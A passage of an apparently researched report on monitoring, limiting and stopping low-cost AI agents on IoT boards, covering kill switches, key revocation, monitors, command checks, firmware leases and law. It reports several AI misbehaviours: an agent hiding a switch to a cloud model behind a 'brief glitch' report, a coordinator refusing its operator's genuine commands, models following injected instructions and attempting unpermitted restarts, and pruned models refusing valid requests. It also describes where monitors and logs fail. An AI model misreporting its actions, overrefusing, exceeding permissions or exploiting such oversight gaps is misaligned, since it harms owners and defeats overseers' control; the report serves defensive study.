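MuleSoft also claims that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". Axios attributes this claim to the company and reports no test result. It may well be true for credentials that the product manages, because a server can reject a password without the agent's cooperation. It is much less likely to be true for credentials the product doesn't track, such as a second key that an employee pasted into a settings page.

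Anthropic has published test results on how well its automated monitor notices that an agent is misbehaving, which is a different part of the problem. It ran the monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught eight attacks in all ten runs, caught 12 in only some runs, and missed 20 in every run. The attacks were designed to be difficult and did not involve cheap devices. But somebody has to notice a problem before using a kill switch, so poor detection makes even a perfect switch less useful.

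OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay between detecting a problem and stopping it. Its monitor alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says this new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. This is the company's own judgement about a past event, which is easier to get right than a future one.

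None of these products was built for the greenhouse. The owner typed the access key into a setup page, so no company system manages it, and the relay needs no credential. A test for such devices would have to measure how long after the stop order the device sends its last request to the model, and how long all its outputs take to reach a safe position. MuleSoft's claim concerns only the time to the last request, so it doesn't cover a board that stops calling the model but leaves its heater on indefinitely.

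### What the provider cannot see or reach

A provider revokes an account's access without knowing where the devices are. It has an email address, perhaps a payment card, and the internet address the requests come from. DroneDJ notes that the internet addresses exposed in the Romo case could reveal roughly where the homes were. That might place the board in the right town, but it would not show whether the board was in a greenhouse or the house next door.

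If the owner uses the same key on ten boards, revoking it because of a faulty pump also stops the board that heats the greenhouse. A small company that puts its own key into every product it sells would have the same problem on a much larger scale, because the provider could not stop one customer's device without stopping everyone's.

The FoloToy case shows that a ban may do little to stop someone who wants to continue. Its bears already offered a choice of models, and FoloToy says its toys do not rely on any single provider by default. The greenhouse owner could also get around a ban by opening a new account and entering the new key on the board's setup page, which might take 15 minutes. An owner who switched to a local model would not need an account.

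Revocation should last much longer on a forgotten board, because nobody is there to enter a new key, unless the firmware already has a second provider to fall back on. This is encouraging, because forgotten boards most need an outside means of stopping them. But revocation is also most dangerous on these boards, because nobody will notice if a heater is still on.

### The dispute over central cut-off

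One argument for central cut-off is its speed. When an agent is sending abusive messages or attacking other computers, outsiders have no faster way to stop it. OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of PIRG's report, without locating any of the bears or going to court. DJI repaired vacuums in 24 countries without contacting their owners. A provider can also easily reverse a mistaken cut-off by accepting the key again.

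The strongest objection to remote cutoffs is the case of Moxie, whose owners lost a working product because a company ran out of money. A device that can be cut off remotely will sooner or later be cut off for a reason unrelated to safety. AppleInsider used the closure to argue that models should run on the device itself. That would have protected Moxie's owners, but it would also take away the provider's ability to see the conversation and end it. The Kumma case shows why someone might want the provider to be able to do both.

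A provider can suspend a customer under its own policies, and the greenhouse owner cannot appeal to a judge before the heater stops responding. If providers cut people off carelessly, the most capable owners will move to local models, and providers will be left overseeing the people who needed it least.

The Romo case is a weaker argument against cut-off than it first appears. Azdoufal's access was dangerous because DJI's system could show the inside of people's homes and operate the machines there. A model provider that can only refuse an API key has much less power to misuse or lose. Someone who stole that power could stop many agents but could not look through a camera or turn on a heater. Stopping the agents could still be serious in winter, when turning off a heater can do more damage than leaving it on.

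On balance, providers should have the power to cut agents off, because otherwise no outsider could stop most agents that run on remote models. How quickly they use it should depend on the danger. They should immediately revoke the key of an agent that is attacking other people's computers. For an unpaid bill or a retired model, they can send several warnings first, as Embodied did in effect when its servers kept running after its first announcement. Warnings won't help an owner who no longer reads the email account they are sent to. The safety of that owner's greenhouse depends on whether the firmware turns the heater off when the model stops responding, which the provider cannot arrange remotely.

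## What controlled experiments show about watching and limiting agents

Unlike botnet seizures or vendor cut-offs, experiments can measure parts of oversight separately, such as how soon a command is recorded and how many bad commands a check stops, but few such experiments exist. The survey *Multi-agent LLMs on the Cloud-Edge-IoT Continuum* covers 45 studies, of which 29 used physical hardware and only six published code or data. None of its three studies on keeping agents' state and connections intact tested this over an unreliable connection.

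### A home with three agents

Zhan and colleagues at Imperial College London built the testbed most relevant to oversight. Three agents, running on a Mac mini, an Android phone and a small PC, jointly managed a home with real devices. They exchanged messages through MQTT, a lightweight system in which a central program called a broker passes each message to its subscribers. The lights, speakers, cameras and sensors were not agents and only carried out commands.

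None of these computers is a microcontroller. A small PC that the group added later has 7.5 gigabytes of memory, about 15,000 times as much as an ESP32-S3 has built in. Timings on a five-dollar board may therefore be worse. The weaknesses probably apply to such a board too, since it has less room for protections than a Mac mini does.

### How quickly a record appears

The researchers measured a mean delay of 116.7 milliseconds, spread over four stages, between an agent's command and a confirmed record of it. A motorised door lock takes about 500 milliseconds to move, so on average the record exists before the door is open. A solid-state relay has no moving parts and takes less than 5 milliseconds. If the greenhouse heater used one, it would be on for about a tenth of a second before any record of it existed.

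This hardly matters for a heater, but it would matter for a device that acts quickly and irreversibly. With the lock, about 380 milliseconds remain to cancel the command, which might be enough for a program but not for a person who has to read the record first. With the relay, the record always comes too late to prevent the action. A mean also doesn't show the slowest cases, which a safety engineer would want to know about.

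The testbed also gives some idea of how fast a stop order could be sent. Over 50 trials of each arrangement, sending a message took an average of 35 milliseconds to one agent, 55 to four agents in turn, and 35 to all agents in a single broadcast. These times cover only the sending, and an agent must still receive the order and obey it.

### Complete records that prove little

Provenance is the record of which agent issued a command, when and why. It was complete for all 100 commands the agents issued while cooperating. But the records were accurate only because the agents filled them in correctly. The system could not verify that the agent named in a record had issued the command. Zhan and colleagues found no cryptographic enforcement of provenance in any of the agent software they used or examined.

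A complete log is still far better than MimiClaw's chat history, which omits the tool calls. If a mistake by the agent caused a greenhouse fire, the log would probably show it, but if an intruder caused it, the log might point to the wrong agent, and an investigator could not tell.

*Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) describes a system for detecting tampering with agents' records. It groups the records into batches, signs each batch and links it to the previous one. The system detected the tampering in all 500 trials with altered, replayed or deleted records. With 256 records in a batch, the protection added only 0.672 bytes per record.

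Signing would take more storage per record in the greenhouse. Each batch needs about 136 extra bytes, which is trivial when 256 records share them. An agent that takes 50 steps a day would need five days to fill such a batch, and its latest records would be unprotected until then. Signing every 100-byte record separately would more than double its size, so 4 megabytes of storage would last about eleven months instead of more than two years. Signing once a day would be a sensible compromise, adding under 3 bytes per record.

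A signature shows that nobody has changed a record since the holder of a particular key signed it, but not that the heater came on or that the board was running trustworthy software at the time. Attestation is meant to check the software.

Having another AI read the logs would save the owner time but add a risk. In the same study, agents working from ordinary text logs carried out hostile instructions in 39 of 50 trials and wrongly declared incidents resolved. Anyone who can get text into a log may therefore be able to influence the agent meant to check it.

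### Two failures the researchers did not expect

While running the testbed, Zhan and colleagues found two problems they had not planned to study. In one, the agents' knowledge of shared tasks diverged. The agents sent each other full task descriptions and each kept its own copy, but within minutes the copies differed. One agent took part in an experiment over MQTT while its Telegram session had no record of the experiment.

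The greenhouse owner would probably use Telegram to ask what the agent had been doing, and this failure suggests that the answer could be wrong even without tampering. The researchers responded by adding a separate agent that only keeps a shared, dated history of events. It issues no commands and has no device passwords, so a fault in it can't turn on a heater. But it needs its own small PC, which costs many times more than the board in the greenhouse.

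The other problem arose after the researchers sent a series of false messages to test provenance. The agent that coordinated the others began to treat all MQTT traffic as suspect and refused its operator's genuine commands. The operator had to use Telegram to resolve this.

This is a serious problem for stop mechanisms because an order to stop is also a command. Ordinary firmware accepts or rejects commands according to fixed rules, but a language model can reject one because of earlier input. A stop mechanism should therefore work regardless of the model's output, for example by cutting power to the heater's relay.

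### Gaps in monitoring

When the phone's network connection changed, monitoring stopped for 35.7 seconds. During that time, agents could still operate devices without any record appearing, and a door lock could open and close 35 times.

Zhan and colleagues regard this figure as an upper bound, because the phone switched from Wi-Fi to a connection intended mainly for software developers. A phone that switched to a mobile network would probably reconnect sooner. The greenhouse board may do worse because it has only Wi-Fi, so its gap would last as long as the outage. Unless the board saved its records and sent them later, nobody would know what its stored rules or local model had done during the outage.

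The researchers suggest that agents should postpone safety-critical actions when the network seems unstable. This would work well for a door lock during a half-minute outage, but badly for a heater during a week without Wi-Fi in January, when doing nothing is dangerous.

The unannounced switch from a local to a cloud model on the same testbed revealed a different gap in oversight. After the researchers forced the local model to fail, information about the home began to leave the house, but the agent reported only a "brief glitch". The MQTT messages looked normal, and the audit record did not show the change. Only the DNS records, which list the internet names that a computer looks up, contained evidence of it.

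As a result, the owner, who had chosen a local model for privacy, knew less about the switch than whoever handled the home's DNS lookups, which is often the internet company. Nearly all owners never read DNS records, so they would have gone on believing that their data stayed at home. Zhan and colleagues propose either blocking the switch for sensitive tasks or adding a note to the audit record whenever it happens, but they did not build or test either remedy. The note would add almost no overhead, and a later investigator could use it to find out which company to ask for the missing part of the record.

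### From a record to an alarm

A record is of little use during an emergency unless a person or program recognises that something is wrong. A year earlier, the same laboratory had tested a monitor that ran on a small home PC and looked for suspicious sequences of commands (Zhan, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025, *AegisMCP*). The test home had 19 simulated devices and one real camera with a siren. The researchers generated one to two days of ordinary activity and made about a tenth of the sessions attacks, such as sending private data to an outside server.

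With its alarm set to go off in no more than about 2% of harmless sessions, the monitor caught 55.7% of the attacks. A monitor with access only to network traffic caught 12.7%. An internet provider's view of a home is closer to the second monitor's, which is a reason not to expect much from outsiders who watch traffic.

A false-alarm rate of 2% is also high enough to be a problem. The greenhouse agent runs 144 cycles a day, so if each cycle counted as a session, it would set off about three false alarms daily, and most owners would stop reading them within a week.

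The monitor analysed activity in ten-second batches. Its model needed less than a millisecond for each batch, but it could not raise an alarm until the batch ended. A record that appears within a tenth of a second may therefore wait up to ten seconds before the monitor judges it, and the lock would have opened long before then.

This monitor would also be hard to use with the cheapest agents. It reads commands as they pass between an agent and its tools in the Model Context Protocol, the standard that Animus also uses. MimiClaw runs the agent loop and the tools on the same chip, so there is no such traffic to read. The PC's processor also drew about 23 watts while the monitor was working, over forty times the half a watt that a MimiClaw board draws, and few people would buy a monitor that uses so much more electricity than the agent.

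### Checking commands before they reach the device

An alarm that goes off after a command may be too late, so another approach is to check each command before it reaches the device. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) proposes doing this with a program called the Bridge, which runs on a separate computer between the model and the device. For each device, the Bridge has a file called a manifest that lists the possible actions and the limits on each. If the greenhouse owner used the Bridge for the heater and the model sent a command to set it to 72 degrees, the Bridge would first check that temperature against the limits in the heater's manifest.

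1. The Bridge checks that the action exists. If the heater has no such setting, it rejects the command.
2. It checks whether the model has permission for this kind of action and whether the permission has expired.
3. It checks the type and range of the value. If the manifest allows 5 to 30 degrees Celsius, it rejects 72. The manifest also gives the model the unit in advance, which makes it less likely to send a Fahrenheit number in the first place.
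4. If the command passes, the Bridge sends it to the board in a short message, typically under 50 bytes.

The manifest can also allow a dry run, in which the device returns a predicted result without acting. This makes sense before unlocking a door, for example. Yang confirmed that dry runs work on real boards but did not test whether they prevent mistakes. In the greenhouse at two in the morning, only the model would receive the prediction, and it might approve its own error.

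Unlike the home testbed, this design runs on the cheap chips themselves. The part of the software on the device takes up an extra 27.6 kilobytes of storage and 0.6 kilobytes of memory on an ESP32.

### How the checks performed

Yang tested the checks on a smart lamp that could set its brightness, change its text label and restart. Five language models from four companies had three attempts at each of 60 prompts designed to produce bad commands, and they issued 675 commands. Yang then ran every command through the Bridge and through the checks of three other systems. These were the Model Context Protocol, its small-device version IoT-MCP, and OpenAPI, a standard for describing web services, which needs far more memory than a microcontroller has.

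The two kinds of command that matter most for safety gave these results:

| Kind of command | Number issued | Rejected by Device Context Protocol | Rejected by OpenAPI | Rejected by Model Context Protocol and IoT-MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting the lamp without permission | 138 | 138 (100%) | 138 (100%) | 0 |
| Commands produced by injected instructions | 160 | 125 (78%) | 125 (78%) | 2 (1%) |

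The Bridge's 100% is a good but limited result. The model had no permission to restart the lamp, so the Bridge rejected every restart and would have rejected a sensible one too. The two systems that scored zero have no permissions to check at this level. The test therefore shows that a simple rule works reliably when somebody has written it, and that models often attempt actions they aren't permitted to take. It doesn't show that the Bridge can tell good commands from bad ones. The greenhouse owner has to give the agent permission to use the heater, and the permission check then can't stop it from heating the shed in July.

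The models corrected most numerical errors before sending commands to the Bridge. When a prompt asked for a brightness of 200, they usually sent 100. The Bridge rejected only 11% of the commands in the out-of-range category and 6% of those meant to confuse units, mainly because few were still wrong when they reached it.

### What got through

An injected instruction is text meant to make a model do something its user did not ask for. Yang adapted examples of these instructions from AgentDojo, a public collection for testing agents. In seven of the 160 resulting commands, the model followed the injected instruction and tried to restart the lamp. In the other 153, it put the injected text into the lamp's label. The Bridge blocked all seven restarts. It also blocked 118 of the labels because their text was too long or didn't fit the permitted pattern.

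The remaining 35 commands, or 22%, were all labels that satisfied the rules. None would have made the lamp do anything physical. An odd label on a lamp is harmless on its own, but it could cause harm if another agent later read it and treated it as an instruction. The Bridge can check the length and form of a text, but not what the text would lead a reader to do.

The 78% also depends on a fix that Yang made partway through. In a first run of 295 commands, the Bridge had no rules for text and rejected only 30% of the injection commands, while OpenAPI rejected 50%. Yang added limits on length and pattern, ran the same commands again, and the Bridge matched OpenAPI. Because Yang retested the rules on the same commands, new attacks might get past them more often. The percentages also leave out every case in which a model refused or replied in words, since it gave no command to check, so they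 measure how often bad commands were stopped rather than how often attacks failed overall.

The checks added almost no delay, so speed is not a good reason to leave them out. On the same board, a command and its reply took 15.60 milliseconds with the Device Context Protocol and 15.59 milliseconds with a simple message format that had no checks.

Cost is a better excuse for not using the Bridge, because it needs a second computer. The board carries out whatever the Bridge sends, and it verifies the sender only if the owner turns on optional signatures. Animus avoids the second computer by compiling its limits into the firmware. Like Animus, the protocol does not yet limit how often an agent may repeat a permitted action.

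### Smaller models

Yang's five models all ran on a cloud company's servers. An agent that runs its model locally usually has to use a much smaller one. Zhou and Freeman (2026) conclude in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an Anthropic study, that small models may soon be able to spread across cheap devices with no central point to shut off, though no complete system like this exists yet. The more immediate concern for the greenhouse owner is that a small model will make an ordinary mistake.

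Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, installed a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on a cheap board with 4 gigabytes of memory. The board kept running part of the house while the model answered at about 13 tokens a second. Saxton gave the model six prompts, and its answers passed six of eight checks written beforehand. It set the kitchen light to 40% as asked and correctly converted "about a third" to 33 for the hall light, though it added formatting that Saxton had told it to leave out.

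Saxton had also given the model a list of three devices and told it to refuse requests for anything else. When asked for the garage light, which wasn't on the list, the model still produced a command to switch it on. The command had no effect because no device was connected. One board and six prompts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a model can fail to follow a list in its prompt. Saxton concludes that something outside the model has to compare each command with the list, which the Bridge does in its first check.

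*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in a larger test, which gave 13 models 6,765 requests for a device or function that a simulated home did not have. The four small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, correctly refused fewer than 1% of the requests, while GPT-4o refused 79%. After seeing four worked examples, the best small model refused 22%. These models are now old, and training helped a great deal. One small model that had refused none of the requests at first refused more than 80% after training on similar ones.

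Newer small models are better but still make many mistakes. *SMH-Bench* (2026) tested models on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes. A model with 4 billion parameters completed 46% or 57% of them, depending on the test setting, compared with 84% or 85% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both did worse at setting up automatic rules, such as turning on a light when a sensor detects movement. The small model succeeded in less than a quarter of these tasks, and Gemini in about two thirds. WireClaw's stored rules depend on this kind of work, and a mistake in one would last longer than a single bad command.

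Developers can also prune a larger model, removing parts of it so that it fits on cheaper hardware. At Amazon, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026) pruned and retrained several models for *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* One 4-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 7.7% of valid requests before pruning and 80.8% after they had removed half of it by one method. The pruned model also refused 99.9% of impossible requests, so it would have scored almost perfectly on a test like Saxton's garage light, even though it would have let the seedlings in the greenhouse freeze. Any test of a limit therefore has to include commands that the agent should carry out.

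Zhang and colleagues also ran one unpruned model three times on the same requests, with the usual randomness in its answers. The model was right in some runs and wrong in others on 24.1% of the public benchmark requests that involved several valid actions. An investigator who repeats the request that came before a fire may therefore see the model handle it correctly. A saved copy of the original reply would be much better evidence.

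## Published designs for updating, checking and halting devices

Engineers were working on how to repair, inspect and stop neglected devices long before anyone put an AI agent on one. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has published ways to update a device's firmware safely, to prove which firmware it is running and to restrict which addresses it can contact. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere have built a timer that restarts a device unless its operator's server keeps giving it permission to run. The IETF documents are specifications, so they don't show that any product works as they describe. The timer exists as working prototypes on a few boards.

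### A signed firmware update

The update process in *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021) relies on a manifest, a small file that describes the new firmware and how to install it. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things (IoT)* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, 2022) specifies what the manifest must contain.

1. The volunteer compiles the firmware and computes its digest, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
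2. The volunteer writes a manifest containing the digest, the type of board, the storage location and a sequence number higher than the last one, then signs it with a private key.
3. The board downloads the manifest and checks the signature with the matching public key, which it has held since it was set up. If the check fails, it does not download the firmware.
4. The board compares the sequence number with the one it has stored and rejects a lower number.
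5. The board downloads the firmware, computes the digest itself and compares it with the one in the manifest.
6. The board stores the new firmware and restarts. The bootloader, a small program that runs before anything else, checks the firmware again and starts it.
7. The board reports that it is running the new version.

The sequence number stops an attacker from installing an old version of the firmware that has a genuine signature but a well-known vulnerability. The number belongs to the manifest, not the firmware, so the volunteer can still return to an older version by issuing a new manifest for it.

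A board that has spent two years in a drawer is harder to protect, because an attacker could send it a year-old update and the board would accept it as new. Moran and colleagues suggest putting an expiry date in the manifest, but this works only if the board has a clock that an attacker can't turn back.

The power may also fail halfway through an installation. To recover from invalid firmware, the 2021 architecture allows the bootloader either to start another valid version already on the device or to obtain a new one. The first option needs room for the bootloader, the old version and the new version, which MimiClaw's two firmware slots provide. The second saves storage but requires a bootloader that can use the network, and the device is out of service until the download finishes. Neither helps if the new firmware is genuine and starts normally but misreads the thermometer.

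A signature shows who approved the firmware, but not whether the firmware is any good. Moran describes an update as "essentially authorized remote code execution", and Moran and colleagues see few remaining defences if an intruder takes over the trusted signer. The unknown sender who disabled the Mozi botnet had this kind of power and used it fairly benignly. Moran and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the signing key away from any networked computer. A key-storage chip attached to an online server isn't enough, because an intruder on the server could use the chip to sign firmware.

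A device can also require a second signature, from its operator, before it installs an update. This would protect the greenhouse owner from an update that removed the heater's time limit, perhaps because the volunteer didn't know that anyone relied on it. But a forgotten board would never be updated, because nobody would be there to approve the change. Automatic updates are probably better for neglected hardware, even though they give more power to whoever holds the signing key.

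Signatures may also become insecure while the boards that rely on them are still in use. The architecture recommends that unchangeable bootloader code use signatures that quantum computers cannot forge, and in 2021 it gave 2030 as a worst-case estimate for when older signatures might fail. A board installed in 2026 could still be running in 2036.

### Proof of which firmware is running

A hijacked device could skip an update and still report the latest version number. Attestation replaces that report with cryptographic proof. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) divides the work into three roles. The attester, which is the device, produces signed evidence about its software. The verifier compares the evidence with a list of approved values. The relying party uses the verifier's result to decide whether to deal with the device.

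In the greenhouse, the relying party could be the model provider, if it chose to serve only boards whose firmware had no known faults. The verifier would send the board a random number. The board would sign that number together with its firmware's digest, so that nobody could pass off old evidence as new. The verifier, perhaps run by the firmware's maintainers, would look up the digest and report the result to the provider.

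Altered firmware could report false information about itself, so something else has to measure it before it runs. The industry standard DICE uses a secret in the chip that only the first code to run after a restart can read. This code combines the secret with a digest of the next program to make a key, then hides the secret until the next restart. Altered firmware gets a different key, so it can't sign as the original. According to *The Lazarus Effect* (Huber, Hristozov and colleagues, 2020), the chip makers NXP and Microchip had already adopted DICE.

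Evidence covers only what the device measured at the time it measured it, and Birkholz and colleagues note that the device's state might change immediately afterwards. Stored data is a more serious gap for agents. Huber and colleagues point out that an attacker could take control by changing data that the firmware reads, such as settings, which the digest may leave out because they are supposed to change. An agent's memory file and WireClaw's stored rules are data of this kind. A board with a rule to run the heater all summer could therefore produce evidence that matches the expected values. Its maintainers could include the rules in the digest, but then every new rule would produce a value that was not on any list of accepted values.

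The model's choices are even harder to verify. If the model runs on another computer, the board's evidence doesn't cover it at all. If it runs locally, the digest could cover every parameter but would still only identify the model. Zhang and colleagues found that the same model can answer the same request well once and badly the next time, and its digest would be the same both times. Attestation could help a fire investigator rule out altered firmware as the cause of a bad decision, but it can't show that a decision was sensible.

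A hobbyist who adds a heater tool to MimiClaw creates firmware that no verifier has on record. The design by Birkholz and colleagues lets owners vouch for their own devices. That would suit a company with 200 boards, but it would give a model provider very little reason to trust a device in a stranger's greenhouse.

### A list of permitted contacts

Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD) requires much less of the device. *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019) describes how a device can signal to the network what access it needs to work properly. The device points to a file from its manufacturer, and the network can then allow the listed connections and block the rest. According to *RFC 8520 on Manufacturer Usage Descriptions Released*, a post announcing the specification, a manufacturer can list a cloud service by domain name, or allow contact with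 a local controller or other devices of the same make.

A list of permitted destinations suits a camera. A router that let cameras infected with Mirai contact only their manufacturer's server would have stopped them from scanning for other devices to infect. Such a list also suits a simple agent. The greenhouse board needs to reach only Telegram and one model provider, so a router could block everything else. If the owner had chosen a local model for privacy, the list could leave out every cloud provider, and the router would then block the kind of silent switch to a cloud model that Zhan and colleagues observed.

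A manufacturer's list of allowed sites works badly for an agent that can open any web page, because nobody can predict which pages it will need. Allowing the whole web restricts almost nothing, while allowing only ten sites makes the agent fail whenever the answer is on another site. One compromise is to send all the agent's web requests through a single browsing service and list only that service, which would then have to do the filtering.

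Even a short list controls where messages go but not what they contain. An instruction to heat the shed in July would come from the permitted model provider, so the list would not block it.

It is also unclear who should write the list for a hobby board. The company that sold the board doesn't know what software it will run, and the volunteer who wrote the firmware doesn't know which provider the owner will choose. The owner knows both, but few owners will write a technical file for their router. The router also has to support MUD.

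### A timer that needs permission

Malicious software can block updates by preventing a device from restarting. *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* (Xu, Huber and colleagues, 2019) presents CIDER, a system that restarts the device anyway.

CIDER builds on the watchdog timer, a common component that restarts a device if its software stops sending a regular signal. An ordinary watchdog detects a crash, but malicious software can keep sending the signal. CIDER's authenticated watchdog timer accepts only a signed message from the operator's server, so the device can keep running without a restart only if the server keeps sending these messages.

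1. After every restart, trusted boot code runs first. It starts the timer, locks its own storage against changes until the next restart and hands control to the firmware.
2. Before the time runs out, the firmware gets a random number from the timer and sends it to the server, along with attestation evidence.
3. If the server approves of the firmware, it returns a signed ticket containing the random number and the extra time allowed.
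4. The timer checks the ticket and extends the deadline.
5. If no valid ticket arrives in time, the timer restarts the device. The boot code checks whether the server still approves of the firmware and, if not, installs a replacement.

Under CIDER, hijacked firmware can't forge a ticket, and the device restarts if the firmware doesn't request one. The design assumes that the server is secure. The DJI Romo case shows why that assumption matters, since anyone who controlled a CIDER server could choose the software on every device.

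Replacing the firmware may not be enough for an agent, because a WireClaw board could return with approved firmware and the same bad rule. The server can send new data as well as new code, but somebody would first have to find the rule.

### Hardware and cost

Xu and colleagues tested CIDER on three boards: a HummingBoard Edge (about $240), a Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3 (about $35, plus $120 for its base board), and an STMicroelectronics Nucleo board (about $15). No microcontroller had a built-in authenticated timer, so they connected a separate one. The timer's chip cost less than $3 in bulk, and they estimated that a different pair of chips would bring the cost below $1. If a manufacturer earns $1 on a $5 board, adding a $1 timer would eliminate its profit unless it raised the price.

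The timer barely slowed the boards. On the cheapest of the three, renewing every minute reduced performance by 0.64%. Starting up took 4.35 seconds instead of 0.01, or about 30 seconds when the board had to install a small update, but these delays hardly matter in a greenhouse. Xu and colleagues also ran each board for a day with a renewal every four hours and saw nothing abnormal. That is a reasonable test of compatibility, but it doesn't show how thousands of boards would behave over ten years.

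Huber and colleagues considered the separate timer too elaborate for small devices because it was about as complex as the devices it protected. Their system, Lazarus, runs the timer as software in a protected area of the processor and needs no added chip. It uses about 93 kilobytes of storage and 8 kilobytes of memory. It also prevents the firmware from wearing out the storage by writing to it endlessly, or from entering a sleep state that would stop the timer.

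Lazarus uses a protection feature of recent ARM processors. The ESP32-S3 has a different kind of processor, so using Lazarus there would mean rebuilding it around whatever isolation that chip offers. The prototype used an ESP8266, an older relative of the ESP32, only to connect to Wi-Fi. Huber and colleagues assumed that nobody would compromise the ESP8266, though they acknowledged that people had done so before. On the greenhouse board, one chip handles both the Wi-Fi and the agent.

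A later analysis, *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* (2024), disputes the claim that either system can always recover a device. It finds that attackers could make devices unavailable by manipulating the tickets, and that a weakness in the trusted code could let them prevent recovery altogether.

### A lease for 10,000 boards

Suppose a company rents out 10,000 greenhouse boards and each has to renew its lease every six hours. The fleet would make 40,000 renewals a day, or about one every two seconds. In Lazarus, a renewal exchanges 288 bytes, not counting connection overhead, so the fleet would use about 11.5 megabytes a day. The table below compares other lease lengths, using the processor load that Huber and colleagues measured.

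| Lease length | Renewals a day | Data a day | Processor load on each board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1,440,000 | 415 megabytes | 0.08% |
| 1 hour | 240,000 | 69 megabytes | 0.01% |
| 6 hours | 40,000 | 11.5 megabytes | Not measured |
| 24 hours | 10,000 | 2.9 megabytes | 0.001% |

Even the ten-minute lease is cheap, so cost is no reason to choose a long one. A shorter lease lets the company stop a board sooner, but a longer one keeps the boards running through longer outages. With a six-hour lease, a board restarts within six hours if the company refuses to renew. If the company's server is unreachable for more than six hours, permission expires on all 10,000 boards, including those that were working properly.

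Shorter outages also stop boards that renew only at the last moment. With renewals spread evenly over the day, a one-hour outage would stop about 1,700 boards. If each board instead renewed its six-hour lease every three hours, it would always have at least three hours left, and an outage shorter than three hours would stop no boards. The company would handle 80,000 renewals a day, which is still very few.

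CIDER can take longer than one lease to stop a board. Firmware can collect a boot ticket in advance, which lets the board start once more without contacting the server. If a board already has a ticket when the company refuses renewal, it could restart with the same firmware and run for another six hours. Stopping it could then take about twelve hours in the worst case, unless the company sets a shorter first lease after each restart.

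A lease also gives attackers a new way to halt the fleet, by keeping the server offline for six hours. Xu and colleagues cite a 2015 finding that fewer than 1% of such attacks lasted more than a day. Devices with a one-day lease would therefore have kept running through nearly all of them, but stopping a dangerous board would take a day.

Automatic renewal would also extend a forgotten heater's lease for years, because the server checks the firmware but not whether anyone still wants the agent. The company could add a second, one-year lease that only the owner can renew, by answering a message. Owners who ignored the message would lose their agent, which is acceptable only if the greenhouse stays safe without it.

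### Why "off" may not be safe

Unlike cancelling an access key, a watchdog restart usually turns the heater off, because the pin loses its voltage and the relay opens. That is desirable in July, but on a January night an outage of more than six hours could freeze the seedlings in all 10,000 greenhouses. The owner could wire the relay the other way, so that the heater comes on when the board stops, but then a failed board might overheat the greenhouse.

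A greenhouse has to stay within a safe temperature range, so something must keep working to maintain it. Xu and colleagues suggest a "safe mode" for devices that have a job to do without the internet. The device stores a second, simpler firmware that the main firmware can't alter, and runs it with the network switched off. In their example, a lift keeps moving people but stops sending diagnostic data.

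The greenhouse version could be a plain thermostat, without a model, that turns the heater on below 8 degrees and off above 12. It would still need a time limit like the one in Animus, in case the thermometer got stuck at 4 degrees. The thermostat would also make it easier to stop the agent. A company will hesitate to refuse if it knows that doing so may kill a customer's plants, but if the heating continues without the agent, the company can refuse on suspicion and investigate afterwards.

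*Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* gives some evidence for this approach. Its improved design adds a minimal mode that keeps the device usable during an attack. In tests under network attack, Lazarus was available 1.66% of the time, about 24 minutes a day, while the new design was available 99.95% of the time. That 99.95% includes time in the minimal mode. For the greenhouse, counting that time as available would be fair only if the minimal mode included the thermostat.

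Someone has to choose a device's safe state before anything goes wrong. For smart traffic lights, Xu and colleagues mention flashing red as a temporary routine. A traffic light manufacturer can build that in, but the seller of a bare five-dollar board does not know whether its relay will control a heater, a pump or a lock.

### Keys and the end of support

Each design gives power to whoever holds a key, and each behaves differently when that person or company gives up.

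| Design | Who holds the signing key | At end of support | Hardware on a five-dollar board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed update | The firmware's maintainer, sometimes with the operator | The last version keeps running, with any faults found later | Enough if there is room for two versions |
| Attestation | The device signs evidence; the verifier signs the result | Nobody adds to the list of approved versions | Needs a secret that ordinary firmware cannot read |
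| Manufacturer Usage Description | The manufacturer, if it signs the file | The list goes out of date when a service changes its address | Enough; the router does the work |
| Authenticated watchdog timer | The operator's server | The device loses permission when its last lease expires | Needs an extra chip or a protected area in the processor |

Moran and colleagues say that the last firmware for a discontinued device should have no expiry date, so an abandoned board that uses signed updates keeps working but slowly becomes less secure. An abandoned board on a lease instead stops its normal work within hours. If Moxie had used a lease, every robot would have needed permission from Embodied's server even to run OpenMoxie.

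CIDER allows a handover, because a signed update can replace the server's public key with a new owner's. The company has to send this update before it closes, and a board in storage at the time would miss it. In the Lazarus prototype, a final ticket could give a board at most about 50 extra days, because the prototype stores the extra time as a four-byte number of milliseconds.

A hobbyist could keep the key and run the server on a computer at home. This would prevent a company from abandoning or misusing the board, but outsiders could not use the timer to stop it.

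### Adoption

Remote updates have the best record in practice. Deutsche Telekom's router patch and DJI's vacuum repair show that central updates can work on a large scale, though neither was a test of the IETF's manifest.

Attestation is still developing. The IETF's *SEAT Use Cases* (2026), a July draft, describes compromised devices that keep their network access and the trust of other machines, and proposes attestation as a remedy. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* show that a common format for the approved values was still a draft early in 2026. Verifiers can work without one, but a model provider checking boards from 50 hobby projects might have to handle 50 different formats.

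## Who answers for the device under present and proposed law

Few manufacturers will pay for safer designs unless the law or their customers require them, and European law has started to. By the end of 2027, a company that sells a connected heater controller in the EU will have to supply security updates for years and pay for much of the damage if a defect in the controller causes a fire. These laws protect the greenhouse owner, who combined a bare board with free software, much less, because they place nearly all duties on whoever sells a finished product.

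### European duties on manufacturers

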